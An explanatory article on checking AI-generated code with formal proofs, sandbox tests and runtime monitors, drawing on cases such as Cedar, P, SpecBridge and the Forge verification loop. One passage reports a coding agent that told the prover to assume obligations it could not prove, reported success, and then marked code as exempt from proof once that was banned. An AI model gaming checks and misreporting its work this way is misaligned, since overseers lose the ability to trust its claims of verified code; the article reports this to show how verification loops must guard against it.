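# Combining formal verification, sandbox testing and runtime monitoring to check AI-generated code

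## The three checks and how they form a loop

Formal verification, sandbox testing and runtime monitoring are three ways of checking that a program does what it should. Formal verification uses a machine-checked mathematical proof to show that the program, or a model of it, meets a precise statement of its task. Sandbox testing runs the program on chosen or generated inputs in an isolated environment where it can do no harm. Runtime monitoring checks the program's behaviour while people are using it, and sometimes blocks an action before it happens.

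All three checks are older than AI-generated code. They matter more now because AI coding agents, which are language models that write, run and revise software with little supervision, produce code faster than people can read it. Khachaturov (2026), in *Reliable Software and Security Engineering with Unreliable Tools*, warns of reviewers who skim such code, assume it is correct and approve it.

A verification loop replaces careful human review with automatic checks. The agent proposes a program, a check accepts it or returns the reason for rejecting it, and the agent tries again until the code passes or the attempt ends. Whoever runs the loop needs to know how reliable a pass is. A false acceptance (wrong code that a check lets through) matters little in a program that sorts holiday photographs, but it can injure someone if the program sets the dose on an infusion pump.

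### Formal verification

A proof shows that a program meets its specification, which is a statement of what the program must or must not do, precise enough for a machine to check. The specification is often a contract with a precondition, which the caller must guarantee before the program starts, and a postcondition, which the program must guarantee when it ends. It can also include invariants, which are conditions that must hold at every step.

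Suppose a bank asks an agent for a function that moves money from account `s` to account `t`. The bank's specification could read:

- Precondition: both accounts exist, and the amount is a positive whole number of cents.
- Postcondition: if `s` holds less than the amount, or if `s` and `t` are the same account, no balance changes. Otherwise `s` falls by the amount, `t` rises by the amount, and every other balance stays as it was.
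- Invariant, from one transfer to the next: no balance is negative, and the balances add up to the same total.

The agent returns this:

```
def transfer(s, t, amount):
    from_balance = balance[s]
    to_balance = balance[t]
    if from_balance < amount:
        return "refused"
    balance[s] = from_balance - amount
    history.append((s, t, amount))
    balance[t] = to_balance + amount
    return "done"
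```

Here `balance` is a table in the bank's database and `history` is a list in the program's memory.

A deductive verifier turns the code and its contract into a single logical formula, which Huang and Meyer (2022) write as P ⇒ wp(b, Q) in *A failed proof can yield a useful test*. P is the precondition, b is the body of the function and Q is the postcondition. The "weakest precondition", wp(b, Q), is the least demanding condition on the starting state that guarantees b finishes with Q true. The verifier passes the negation of the formula to an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. Here, those values describe a starting state that meets P but leads to a violation of Q. If the solver proves that no such state exists, the contract holds for every input; any such state it finds is a counterexample.

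The bank's function has a counterexample in which `s` and `t` are the same account, the balance is 100 cents, and the amount is 30. The function reads 100 twice, writes 70, then writes 130, leaving the account with 30 cents more than it started with.

A test could have found this too, but with a million accounts and the sender and recipient drawn at random, only one test in a million picks the same account twice, and people choosing examples by hand tend not to think of it. *Fourteen Years of Software Engineering at ETH Zurich* (2017) discusses a bank class with a similar gap and explains that a programmer writing a transfer has two different accounts in mind. In September 2020 this oversight let an attacker take $8 million in cryptocurrency from the iToken contract of bZx, a decentralised finance platform. The contract's transfer function computed the recipient's new balance from a figure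 read before the deduction. *Finding smart contract vulnerabilities with ConCert's property-based testing framework* (2022) shows that a test of self-transfers exposes the fault, but acknowledges that only somebody who already suspected that case would write one.

It matters that a machine checks the proof. Farchi (2026), in *Trust the Spec, Not the Code*, had ChatGPT generate a money-transfer program and prove that transfers conserve the total. The proof separates the source and target accounts from the rest, subtracts the amount from one, adds it to the other and cancels. That step needs two different accounts, and neither the lemma nor the specification requires them to differ. Farchi reviewed the proof and judged it correct. ChatGPT also drew up a list of situations that a run must include before the conservation check counts as "covered". Farchi approved the list, on which a transfer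 from an account to itself does not appear, and the program then reached 100% coverage. A proof checker would have refused the cancelling step until someone supplied the missing condition. (Farchi says openly that the proof concerns the specification, and that nothing formally ties the generated code to it.)

Solvers work without help, but on hard formulas they may find neither a proof nor a counterexample. With a proof assistant such as Isabelle/HOL or Lean, a person or an AI agent writes the proof, and a small program called the kernel accepts or rejects each step. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) used both kinds of tool. AI agents wrote cryptographic and network software in SPARK, a subset of the Ada language designed for proof, and the verifier split the work into 49,280 proof obligations. Solvers proved nearly all of them, and the agent proved the rest in Isabelle/HOL: a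 lemma about byte indexing and an identity about transposing an 8×8 block of bits. For one encryption scheme, FrodoKEM, Philipp compares about six hours of human supervision with roughly six weeks of work for a junior developer. This is only one comparison, but it helps explain why proof has become a realistic part of a loop. For most of this software, though, the proofs rule out only run-time errors such as overflow and out-of-bounds access, and do not show that the code computes the right thing.

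Model checking suits systems that run indefinitely, such as protocols and controllers. The tool explores every state that a model of the system can reach, and if some path breaks the required property, it prints that path as a counterexample. The result covers every execution of the model, but it applies to the real system only to the extent that the model matches it.

Bounded model checking stops the search at a set limit, for instance after ten passes through each loop. This makes many more programs tractable, but the resulting proof covers only short executions. *The Illusion of Safety* (Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues, 2026) describes a generated C++ program that keeps subtracting divisors from a number and counts the steps. The bounded checker ESBMC reported success with a limit of ten passes, but the counter overflowed on three of eight test inputs, after more than two billion steps.

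### Sandbox testing

A test runs the real program, so someone must first decide what the program may access. A container gives the program its own file system and limits its memory and processor time, but shares the host's operating-system kernel. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer with its own operating system. It uses more resources than a container but is harder to break out of. WebAssembly, a compact instruction format that runs inside another program, confines code to its own block of memory. Khachaturov notes that an error there crashes the WebAssembly instance but leaves the host running. Khachaturov's rule is that generated code in any sandbox gets no network or file access unless someone explicitly grants it.

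Once the code is isolated, testers have several ways of choosing inputs:

- A unit test fixes one input and its answer: moving 30 cents from an account with 100 to an account with 50 must leave 70 and 80.
- A property-based test states a rule, such as "the total stays the same", and a library draws hundreds of random inputs to try against it.
- Fuzzing runs the program on very many automatically generated inputs, often malformed ones, to make it fail.
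- Differential testing runs two implementations on the same inputs and compares the results. The bank could compare the new function with its old one, without writing a specification, but a fault that both versions share would go unnoticed.

Compilers can also add sanitizers, extra instructions that report a memory error or an overflow as it occurs, even if the program's output looks normal.

The bank's function has a second fault, and the natural way to find it is to run the code. In the proof, `history` is a mathematical list, which can grow forever. In a container with 512 megabytes of memory, at 100 bytes a record, the list fills the memory after about five million transfers. The program then crashes on the `append` line, after taking money out of one account but before paying it into the other. The proof's logic is sound, but it assumes that every statement completes, and a long enough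 run in a small enough container shows that one may not. An engineer could add the memory limit to the specification and prove something about it, but would have to think of it first. The testers had the same problem with the self-transfer.

Sanitizers and ESBMC often flag different programs. Mahmud and colleagues applied both to C++ answers to programming-contest tasks, most of them written by three open-weight language models and the rest by people. Among the 4,962 programs that ran at least one test, sanitizers flagged 657 and ESBMC flagged 1,280, but only 120 were flagged by both.

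That overlap is strikingly small, but unfinished checks and excluded inputs explain much of the gap. Of the 537 programs that only the sanitizers flagged, ESBMC reached no verdict on 438 because it ran out of time or could not handle the code. It reported "success" on the other 99, even though a failure occurred when they ran. In the other direction, many of ESBMC's counterexamples use values that the contest rules exclude, because it treats every input as possible. For example, one program subtracts 1 from a number that the user types in, and ESBMC reported an overflow at the most negative integer the machine can hold, a value that no test contained. Whether this is a fault depends on which values users are allowed to enter, which the precondition should specify. The models are also small and dated, so their failure rates are weak evidence about current agents.

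### Runtime monitoring

A monitor checks a running program against a specification, and tools can often generate the monitor from that specification. *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) describes a standard construction in which the monitor is a finite state machine that reads one event at a time and gives a verdict after each. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for AI agents that act through software tools, includes the rule that an airline agent may cancel a reservation only after a check has confirmed that nobody has flown any of its flights. A state machine that checks this rule needs an "unconfirmed" state and a "confirmed" state for each reservation. A cancellation that arrives in the "unconfirmed" state is a violation.

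Some runtime monitors only detect violations, while others can prevent them. *A Survey of Runtime Monitoring Instrumentation Techniques* (Cassar, Francalanza and colleagues, 2017) arranges the designs on a spectrum from asynchronous to synchronous. At the asynchronous end, the program keeps running while the monitor works through a record of events, so the alarm comes after the action. At the synchronous end, the program waits for the monitor's verdict, so the monitor can block an action before it takes effect. Waiting slows the program, and any monitor uses some memory and processing power.

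Blocking an action may not be enough to keep people safe, because a car is still moving after the monitor blocks its steering command. For vehicles and robots, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) therefore add a backup controller in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*. When the monitor finds that the main controller is no longer trustworthy, a simpler controller with proved safety properties takes over and can, for example, apply the brakes.

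A monitor receives only the execution that actually occurs, and only the part that has occurred so far, which puts a hard limit on what it can decide. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) defines the verdict after a finite run as "true" if every possible infinite continuation satisfies the property, "false" if none does, and "?" otherwise. We can apply this definition to three statements about the bank.

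A single negative balance refutes the property "no balance is ever negative", but observation can't confirm it while the bank stays open, because the next transfer might break it. Properties that a finite run can refute are called safety properties.

"Transfer 4711 will eventually settle" behaves the other way round. It becomes true when the transfer settles but can never become false, because the transfer could still settle later, however long the wait has been. This makes it a liveness property, meaning that something good must eventually happen and no finite run can rule it out.

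A runtime monitor can never reach a verdict on "Every transfer will eventually settle." Whatever has happened so far, new transfers could keep arriving and never settle, or every transfer could settle. Amjad and colleagues use a statement of the same form, about requests and acknowledgements, as their example of a property for which no monitor is useful.

The practical remedy is to set a deadline. "Every transfer settles within two hours" is a safety property, so a monitor can detect a violation as soon as a transfer goes past two hours without settling. However, somebody has to choose the limit, and a harmless transfer that exceeds it will set off an alarm. Ferrando and Cardoso (2021), in *Towards Partial Monitoring*, recommend checking whatever can be checked in properties that can't be fully monitored. For example, if each transfer must settle exactly once, a monitor can at least catch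 one that settles twice.

The third fault in the bank's software comes from a change in an outside service. Suppose the bank sends payments to other banks through a service that accepts amounts in cents. The proof assumes this, and the tests use a stand-in that behaves the same way. The service's owner then changes the unit to whole dollars. The bank's code has not changed and its proof is still valid, but the assumption behind it is now false, so a payment of 3,000 cents arrives as 3,000 dollars. A monitor that compares each receipt with the request detects the first such payment, but only after the money has gone.

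*Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) recommends monitoring when nobody can model a system's surroundings accurately enough in advance. SOTERIA includes such a check, which stops the system when a tool returns a result that breaks its contract. The earlier proof relied on that contract, so it no longer supports any conclusion.

### What each result establishes

Let A(x) mean that the assumptions hold for input x, and S(x) that the program meets its specification on x. A proof shows that, for every x, if A(x) then S(x). A failed test shows that S(x) is false for some x. Passed tests show that S(x) holds for the sampled inputs, but give only a statistical bound on the failure rate for other inputs. A monitor's verdict covers one run up to the present, on the inputs that run has received.

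| Check | If it passes | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | The program meets the specification on every input that fits the assumptions | Inconclusive: the program, the specification or the prover may be at fault |
| Bounded proof | The same, for executions up to the bound | A short execution breaks the specification, perhaps on an input that never occurs |
| Test | The program met the specification on these inputs, in this environment | At least one input makes the program break the specification |
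| Monitor | This run has broken no monitored rule so far | This run has broken a rule |

Huang and Meyer point out that a proof is informative when it succeeds, whereas a test is informative when it fails. The strength of a successful proof depends on how much the set of assumptions A contains. A always includes the trusted computing base, which consists of the proof checker, compiler, language runtime and hardware model. The proof doesn't cover these components, but the guarantee holds only if all of them are correct.

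### The return paths

The loop has five stages, in order: specification, generator, proof, sandbox and production. Code moves forward through these stages, and failures go back to an earlier one. It helps to ask how far back each failure should go.

The shortest feedback path runs from a failed proof or test back to the generator. *Specification-Driven Development as the Foundation of AI-Native Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026) describes this cycle as rejection sampling. The generator produces candidates, a deterministic validator discards those that fail, the diagnostics go into the next attempt, and a fixed budget limits the process. Adding a check to the validator strengthens the guarantee on all later code without retraining the model. In the bank's case, the agent receives the counterexample (same account, 100, 30) and adds a line that handles equal accounts. Every check then has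 to run again because an edit that satisfies one specification can break another, as *Position* (2025) warns.

An agent under pressure to pass a check can also subvert the check. In one of Philipp's early runs, the agent could not prove some obligations, so it inserted a command telling the prover to assume them and reported success. A human reviewer noticed, and Philipp forbade the command. The agent then began marking pieces of code as exempt from proof. Philipp could not solve this with a blanket ban because some code legitimately needs the exemption.

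A failure found by one check can also be used in another. Huang and Meyer's tool Proof2Test turns a solver's counterexample into a runnable test. Their first example is a function that should return the largest element of an array. The prover reports only that the postcondition "might be violated". The generated test calls the function on the array (0, 8) and gets 0, which shows that the loop stops one element early. *FlyCatcher* (2026) connects testing to runtime monitoring by using a language model to derive runtime checkers from a program's existing tests.

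Some failures have to be traced back to the specification. If a program has a valid proof and then fails a test, the specification or one of the assumptions is wrong or incomplete. Philipp's agents wrote an implementation of SSH, the protocol for secure remote login, that put two fields in the wrong order when deriving encryption keys. Every proof obligation passed and the opening handshake succeeded, but the first encrypted packet failed against OpenSSH, an independent implementation. The proofs missed the error because nobody had written the order of the fields into the specification. If an agent repairs only the code, the next version could contain the same error. This is a problem of specification fidelity, which is how well the formal text captures what people wanted.

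Sending a failure to the wrong stage of the loop can do damage. In Huang and Meyer's sample bank class, a transfer subtracts the amount from one account and then deposits it in the other. If both are the same account, transferring 30 takes the balance from 100 to 70 and back to 100, as a customer would expect. The contract requires a final balance of 70, so a prover correctly reports a violation, but the code is harmless and the contract should be changed. If the loop returned every counterexample to the generator, it would ask the agent to break working code. Someone who knows what the bank intended has to decide whether the code or the contract is wrong.

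The longest path starts in production. In *Protocol-Driven Development*, He and Yu (2026) propose giving the generator each violation a monitor records as context for its next attempt. They expect live traffic to reveal problems that may not have appeared in simulation, including memory leaks, race conditions (errors that depend on the timing of simultaneous operations) and drift in outside components. The bank would turn its 3,000-dollar receipt into a new test, correct the stand-in service, and add the unit of payment to the specification as an invariant for the monitor to check.

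The design by He and Yu and the research agenda by Zheng and colleagues use all three checks, but both are proposals. Many of the loops that people have built and measured combine only two. Philipp's loop uses proof and tests but no monitor. *From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026) also combines proof and tests, in an audit of generated control code. The solver Z3 proved some safety rules for all valid inputs, and randomised tests covered the rules it could not handle. The tests missed a violation of one rule.

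SOTERIA combines proof with a monitor but has no tests of the kind described here. It broke no rules over 207 tasks, while the best competing methods followed the rules at most 93% of the time. SOTERIA's score is perfect in large part because the monitor blocks every call that would break a rule. The score also measures compliance only with rules that a language model drafted and people then checked against the airline's or shop's written policy. *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* (2026) builds its loop from three formal verifiers.

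Adding a third check takes extra work when the prover, the test generator and the monitor each need the bank's rules in a different notation, because someone has to keep three copies consistent. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* notes that a monitor can often reuse the specification from the proof.

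## One specification for proofs, tests and production checks: Amazon's Cedar and P

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, has for years used each specification it writes for several checks. People wrote most of this software, but later loops for AI-generated code use the same methods. For the access-control language Cedar, engineers prove properties of a model and then check test results against the same model. With the modelling language P, they check a design against a specification, then check the running system's logs against it.

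### Cedar: prove the model, test the program

Applications use Cedar to decide who may do what. A to-do-list application might have one policy that permits users to do anything with a list they own, and another that forbids interns from creating lists. When a user tries to do something, the application sends Cedar a request. Cedar allows it if at least one "permit" policy applies and no "forbid" policy does. A bug in Cedar can therefore expose data in any application that relies on it.

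*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called verification-guided development. The team writes each core component twice, once as a short, readable model in Lean and once as production code in Rust. The model can be run on a set of policies and a request, and it returns a decision. The team proves properties of the model and tests whether the Rust code gives the same answers.

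The team considered two ways of using only one version. They could have deployed proved Lean code, since Lean compiles to C, but few engineers know Lean, and debugging a failure could mean stepping through generated C. They could also have verified the Rust code directly, but the available tools could not handle much of Rust's standard library.

The model has 1,673 lines and its proofs have 5,714. The Rust code has 15,693, partly because it includes optimisations, error messages and a parser that the model lacks. One theorem is that a forbid policy overrides every permit. The hardest theorem to prove is that a policy accepted by the validator, which checks policies before anyone uses them, never causes a type error. Cedar ignores a policy if evaluating it causes a type error, for example because it asks whether one user is "less than" another. A forbid policy with such an error would therefore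 fail to block the requests it was written to block.

Work on the proofs exposed four bugs, all in the validator. Lean accepts a recursive function only with a proof that it always finishes, and while trying to write that proof, the team discovered that the validator would run forever on some inputs. They found the other three bugs while trying to prove the theorem about type errors.

For the tests, a fuzzer generates millions of policies, sets of application data and requests, and feeds them to both versions. Any disagreement is a bug in one of them. The Lean authorizer takes a median of 6 microseconds per test and the Rust one 10, so the model is fast enough for this job. Where no model exists, the team tests a property of the Rust code instead. For example, if a program prints a policy as text and parses the text, it should get the same policy back. Each test target runs for six hours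 a day. Together they found 21 bugs:

| Test | Bugs |
|---|---|
| The Rust authorizer agrees with its Lean model | 6 |
| The Rust validator agrees with its Lean model | 4 |
| Printing and parsing a policy gives the same policy | 6 |
| The same, with automatic formatting in between | 2 |
| A policy that the validator accepts causes no type error | 3 |

Testing against a model can correct the specification as well as the code. In one of the ten disagreements between Lean and Rust, the Lean model wrongly rejected `::`, a valid internet address. In another, the two versions measured the length of a string differently. An "é" typed as "e" plus a separate accent is one visible character, two code points and three bytes, and nobody had specified which to count. The team decided the feature would confuse users and dropped it.

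The proofs could not have found the eight parser and formatter bugs, because neither component has a model. A theorem about the model also cannot expose a mistake that exists only in the Rust code, such as a bug the tests found in a third-party package for reading internet addresses. But the tests missed the endless loop in the validator, because random inputs are extremely unlikely to trigger it.

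The division is less strict for some bugs. The three in the last row of the table were found before the team had finished the corresponding proof. The proof would also have exposed them if the model contained the same mistakes.

Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that the random tests missed, including the endless loop. Three needed inputs that the generators failed to produce. One of these was a mistake in the Rust version of `in`, the operator that determines whether a user belongs to a group, and could have affected who gets access. Three more involved malformed input, which the generators did not systematically produce, and three were in functions that no test called. Even a generator that reached every line of the code under test produced many inputs that exercised only the error handling. In a typical run of another generator, 35.5% of the policy conditions were just "true"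 or "false". The team added a generator that reduced this to 9.7%.

*AutoCedar (2026)* uses Cedar's tools to check and repair AI-written policies in a loop. It first fixes a formal target, and a language model then writes a policy. Cedar's validator and its symbolic compiler, which translates policies into logic for a solver, check the policy against the target. Each failure goes back to the model with repair guidance and any counterexample. The target stays fixed, so the model can't pass by weakening it. The loop met the target on all 221 benchmark tasks. In a separate evaluation with 200 reference policies, its policy was equivalent to the reference in 89% of cases, against 66% when the same model wrote the policy directly. A policy can therefore pass every check and still differ from what people wanted, as in the other 11% of cases.

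AWS ran into the same problem of specification fidelity when it replaced the engine that controls access to its services and handles more than a billion requests a second. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*, by Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues, describes how the team built a new engine that had to behave like the old one. They wrote it in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, proved that it met its specification, and translated it to Java. They then used shadow evaluation, in which they sent the new engine copies of real requests and compared its answers with the old engine's, while still acting only on the old engine's answers. The answers differed in corner cases that the specification had not captured. It took eight versions before the two engines agreed, on 10¹⁵ samples.

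### P: check the design, then the logs

Cedar handles one request at a time, which makes it easy to compare two versions. In a distributed system, where many machines exchange messages, the result can depend on the order in which messages arrive and on which machines fail. Brooker and Desai (2025), in *Systems Correctness Practices at Amazon Web Services*, report that many AWS engineers struggled with TLA+, the mathematical specification language that the company first used for such systems. AWS has developed P since 2019 as a more familiar alternative. (Their survey describes Cedar's model as Dafny code; by the 2024 paper it was in Lean.)

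In P, a developer models a system as state machines that send each other messages. The specification is also a state machine, but it only observes events and asserts what must be true of them. According to P's documentation, the specification can't send messages or otherwise affect the system. Because it needs only a stream of events, engineers can later feed it events from a real system instead of the model.

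The P checker explores different orders of messages and failures, and prints the sequence of events that led to any violation. It is good at finding rare bugs but, according to P's documentation, can't prove that none remain. P's *Formal Modeling and Analysis of Distributed Systems* lists other analysis tools the project has since added, including PVerifier.

AWS used P when it changed its storage service S3 so that a read always returns the latest completed write. P's checker helped remove several design bugs early. P's *Case Studies* describes another project, in which a team modelled the protocol that delivers software updates to small internet-connected devices. The team found three bugs in the model that pointed to possible faults in the real code. Someone still had to examine the code, because the model and the code can each contain mistakes that the other does not.

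Let B(M) be the set of event sequences that the model can produce, B(I) the set that the implementation can produce, and S the set that the specification allows. A proof about the model shows that B(M) ⊆ S. To conclude that B(I) ⊆ S, we also need B(I) ⊆ B(M), which means the implementation can produce only sequences that the model can also produce. This relation is called refinement, and a proof about the model does not establish it.

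Cedar's tests check the refinement step on sample inputs by comparing the Rust code with the model. PObserve, which AWS built in 2023, collects event sequences from the implementation and checks directly whether each belongs to S. It can expose a fault in the code even if the model was correct. However, it catches only violations of the rules someone wrote down, whereas Cedar's tests catch any difference between the code's answer and the model's.

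P's documentation includes an example with a lock server, which grants clients exclusive use of a resource. Its specification, `MutualExclusion`, requires that no two clients hold the same lock at once. The check works like this:

1. The server writes a line to its log whenever it receives a request or answers one.
2. A parser turns each line into an event with a time, a type such as "lock request", and a key, here the number of the lock.
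3. PObserve sorts the events from all the logs by time.
4. It passes each event to the specifications that observe that type of event, and uses the key to select the right monitor.
5. The monitor keeps track of whether the lock is taken. If a client asks for a lock that is already taken, the server must answer with an error.

The documentation includes examples of this check on two logs. In the first, PObserve reads 10,000 events, verifies them all and finds no bugs. In the second, the server grants lock 0 when that lock is already taken. PObserve reports "Lock 0 is already acquired, expects lock error but received lock success" and writes a file for replaying the error. It reads 10,003 events from this log and counts 936 as verified. Each check takes about a fifth of a second.

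This result depends on the log and on the parser, which a developer writes by hand. The sample parser in P's documentation produces no event for a line of an unknown type. If a later version of the server worded its "lock granted" message differently, the monitor might never receive those events and could miss a double grant. The order of events depends on their recorded times, so if clocks on different machines disagree, the monitor could miss a violation or report a false one. Because PObserve works from logs, it detects violations only after they happen.

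Developers can also run the same specifications during unit tests, as P's documentation shows for the lock server. Brooker and Desai argue that each additional use makes writing a specification more worthwhile. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, similarly reuses invariants across its checks.

One such use is fault injection, in which engineers deliberately cause delays, errors or crashes and check whether the system still meets its specification. This produces dangerous situations that rarely appear in ordinary logs. Brooker and Desai cite a 2014 study by Yuan and colleagues in which mishandled non-fatal errors triggered 92% of the catastrophic failures examined. Brooker and Desai also describe failures that safety and liveness specifications do not capture well. For example, an overloaded service may stay down even after demand falls slightly, because clients keep retrying failed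 requests. AWS studies such behaviour with simulations.

### Generating assertions from the specification

PObserve checks logs from outside the program. Two efforts from 2026 put checks inside it, as assertions derived from a specification.

*Federated Formal Verification* (Falda, 2026) describes SpecBridge, which the trading company Bullish uses in its Java software. An engineer writes invariants in TLA+ and names them in a label on the Java class that must satisfy them. During compilation, a tool translates each invariant into a Java method that checks the live data. The generated file contains a fingerprint of the specification, so the tool regenerates the checks whenever the specification changes, which helps keep the copies of a rule consistent. Each invariant also has a setting for what happens when it fails. The strictest setting, for tests only, raises an error. The default counts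 the violation and writes an occasional warning. A third setting, for code that must run very fast, only counts violations.

One of these checks exposed a pricing defect in the matching engine, the program that pairs buyers with sellers. When an order took only part of a block of the asset on offer, the engine transferred the right quantity but charged for the whole block. If ten units cost $1,000 and a buyer needed only four, the buyer would get four units but pay $1,000 instead of $400. The defect was in production code, but the assertion caught it in the test environment, not during live trading. It fired the first time the generated check ran on a real test fixture, which is a prepared set of test data.

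A second defect would have overcharged some traders by a factor of 10¹², because one calculation left out a conversion between number scales. An assertion also caught this defect during a unit test. Falda notes that testing alone had missed the pricing defect. The invariant exposed it only because a test supplied data that violated it. In both cases, the specification made an existing kind of test better at detecting defects.

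Bullish also ran CBMC, a bounded model checker, on some C libraries. CBMC found three bugs that sanitizers and the libraries' own fuzz tests had missed, including an integer wraparound in a memory allocator.

Bullish's proofs, which AI agents helped to write, show what can go wrong when a rule exists in more than one notation. Some TLA+ theorems rely on a proof of an equivalent theorem in another tool, such as the proof assistant Coq, and a person vouches that the two match. In one case they did not match, because the TLA+ theorem covered every pair of server logs while the Coq theorem covered only pairs with a common ancestor. A model checker found a six-step counterexample to the TLA+ theorem, and the team added the missing condition. SpecBridge has a similar weakness, because people wrote its rules for translating TLA+ into Java and have tested them, but nobody has proved them correct.

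Farchi applied the idea to AI-generated code when building an online bank with ChatGPT. Farchi turned the lemma that transfers conserve money into an assertion, which checks that all balances add up to the same total before and after each transfer. When Farchi added scheduled transfers, the code grew from 106 lines to 265, but the lemma and the assertion stayed the same, because a scheduled transfer ends in an ordinary one.

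The assertion can catch a case that the proof left out, a transfer from an account to itself. Farchi's simulation picks the source and target at random from only six accounts, so about one attempt in six is a self-transfer unless the generated program excludes them. If self-transfers had created money, the assertion would soon have failed, but it held in every run.

An error that preserves the shared invariant can pass both the proof and the runtime assertion. Farchi asked ChatGPT to rewrite the specification in Z, a formal notation, and the result did not require the paying user to own the account that the money came from, so anyone could spend anyone else's money. The proof did not expose the omission, because theft leaves the total unchanged, and the runtime assertion would have missed it for the same reason. Farchi found it by reading the specification.

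The proofs concern only the specification, and Farchi acknowledges that the assertions do not make up for this. The assertions cover only the runs that Farchi observed, and nobody has proved that the generated code refines the specification. Farchi also wrote the specification, did not inspect the code line by line, and judged it correct from the simulation's output. Farchi recommends closing the gap between specification and code next, either by checking refinement or by generating code together with a proof.

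## Forge: returning verifier failures to the code generator

Forge (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, June 2026) starts from the code, whereas Farchi's proofs started from a specification. Forge extracts formal models from a generated Java program, runs three verifiers on them, and turns each failure into an instruction for the code generator's next attempt.

Forge is for controllers, the programs that determine what a robot or vehicle does next. The generator produces Java because language models are trained on far more Java than Dafny or Lean, and because many makers of safety-critical systems already use mainstream languages.

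### From requirements to models

A run starts with numbered requirements in natural language. For SRanger, a small ground robot, the requirements are to drive forward, turn when an obstacle comes too close, and stop on command. The agent (Claude Opus 4.8, running in the coding tool Claude Code) then writes the program in five steps. It lays out the classes, writes a skeleton that compiles, fills in the sensor and motor code, writes the decision logic, and finally lists any defaults it invented and any requirements it found ambiguous. It also records which requirement each class, method and field implements.

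Forge then runs three quick checks. It compiles the program, looks for requirements without code and code without a requirement, and runs a linter to check the form of the source code. The form matters because Forge can only extract a model from a restricted kind of Java. The decision logic must be a single method with two levels of `if` statements, the outer for the current mode (such as "Moving" or "Turning") and the inner for the possible transitions. The linter rejects many of Java's more compact constructs because they would hide this structure.

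Forge next parses the Java and converts it into a state machine in RoboChart, a modelling language for robots. Each inner branch becomes a transition with a starting mode, a triggering event, a condition and a target mode. Forge then uses templates to generate the input for the three verifiers, directly from the parsed Java for Dafny and from the RoboChart model for the other two.

### What the verifiers establish

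| Verifier | What it proves about the model | Example of a failure | Instruction for the next attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | Each transition meets its contract | A higher-priority branch can send the robot to a different mode | Make the transition depend on a distinguishing event |
| FDR4, a model checker | The controller never gets stuck and never cycles forever without outside input | A mode offers no way out | Add a transition triggered by an event |
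| Isabelle | Every mode has an operation that can run, and the invariants hold | A final mode has no operation | Add an idle step |

Forge records where each part of the formal model came from, so it can describe a failure in terms of the Java source. The agent receives the file and line, an excerpt of the verifier's output, and a suggested fix, and does not need to read the model.

Forge's original templates sometimes produced the contract "true", which any program satisfies, so the verifiers passed code without proving anything about it. Wei and colleagues strengthened the templates and added an audit that rejects such contracts.

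One failure occurred in the Chemical Detector, a robot that searches for gas leaks. Its gas-analysis controller had an empty final mode, which was harmless because the controller had finished its work by then. Dafny and FDR4 accepted the controller, but Isabelle's proof failed because no operation covered that mode. The agent added a step that does nothing on each clock tick, and the proof succeeded. Wei and colleagues fairly use this case to show that the verifiers are not interchangeable. But the controller already behaved correctly, so the loop changed working code only to make the proof succeed.

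Nobody has shown that the extracted model behaves like the Java code. In the notation used for P, the proofs concern B(M), but B(I) ⊆ B(M) remains unproved. The script that builds the RoboChart model has about 4,400 lines, and if it drops a condition, FDR4 and Isabelle will both check the wrong state machine. A parsing error could invalidate the results of all three verifiers. The translation is repeatable and traceable, but Wei and colleagues acknowledge that this does not make it faithful.

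The other gap is between the requirements and the contracts. Forge generates the contracts from the Java, so a mistake in the Java can carry over into them. If SRanger is required to turn 50 centimetres before an obstacle but the Java uses 5, the contract can also use 5. The coverage check would not catch this, because it finds missing implementations but not incorrect ones. "Fully verified" therefore means that the model passed the generated checks, not that the robot meets every requirement.

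### The experiment

Wei and colleagues tested Forge on three published controllers. The third column of results comes from runs in which they hid the verifiers' findings from the agent.

| Controller | Requirements | Lines of Java | Full loop: runs verified | Single attempt: runs verified | Verifier findings hidden: runs verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRanger | 23 | 221 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 5 |
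| Last Response Engine, which keeps an underwater vehicle from colliding | 51 | 613 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 5 |
| Chemical Detector | 81 | 618 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 5 |

Twelve of the 15 full runs needed two iterations, and the other three needed three. No repair broke a check that had passed earlier. The pipeline took about 2 to 15 minutes per run, excluding the agent's writing time. The slow runs were those in which Isabelle failed, because it searched for a proof until it neared its time limit.

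The 0 of 30 result is weaker evidence about the quality of the code than it seems. All ten single attempts at SRanger contained a name that clashed with a reserved word, and all ten at the Chemical Detector failed to compile. Only the attempts at the Last Response Engine usually compiled and then failed on a proof. Still, the repeated errors suggest that simply starting again would not have helped much.

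The verifiers' findings were hidden from the agent to test whether they, and not repetition alone, made the loop work. The agent could still see compiler, linter and translation errors, and each run stopped once those were gone. Every program failed at least one verifier. In six runs the program failed only Dafny's checks, and in two only Isabelle's, so omitting either verifier would have let a faulty program pass as verified. No program failed only FDR4's checks.

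These runs stopped after one or two iterations, so they don't show what a longer series of blind repairs would achieve. Comparing second attempts is more informative. All ten second attempts made without verifier findings failed, while 12 of the 15 made with them passed. The agent clearly needed some information about the failed proofs, but perhaps less than Forge provides. Wei and colleagues did not test a loop that reported only "verification failed", which would also have kept going.

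The experiment by Wei and colleagues shows that the method can work, but does not establish a failure rate for new systems. If the runs are independent, 15 successes out of 15 are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as 82% on the three controllers tested. For controllers in general, three successes out of three are compatible with a rate as low as 37% at the same confidence level. All three controllers are also state machines of the kind the extraction rules were built for, and only one language model wrote the code. Wei and colleagues suggest a pacemaker, a steam boiler and a mine pump as harder tests.

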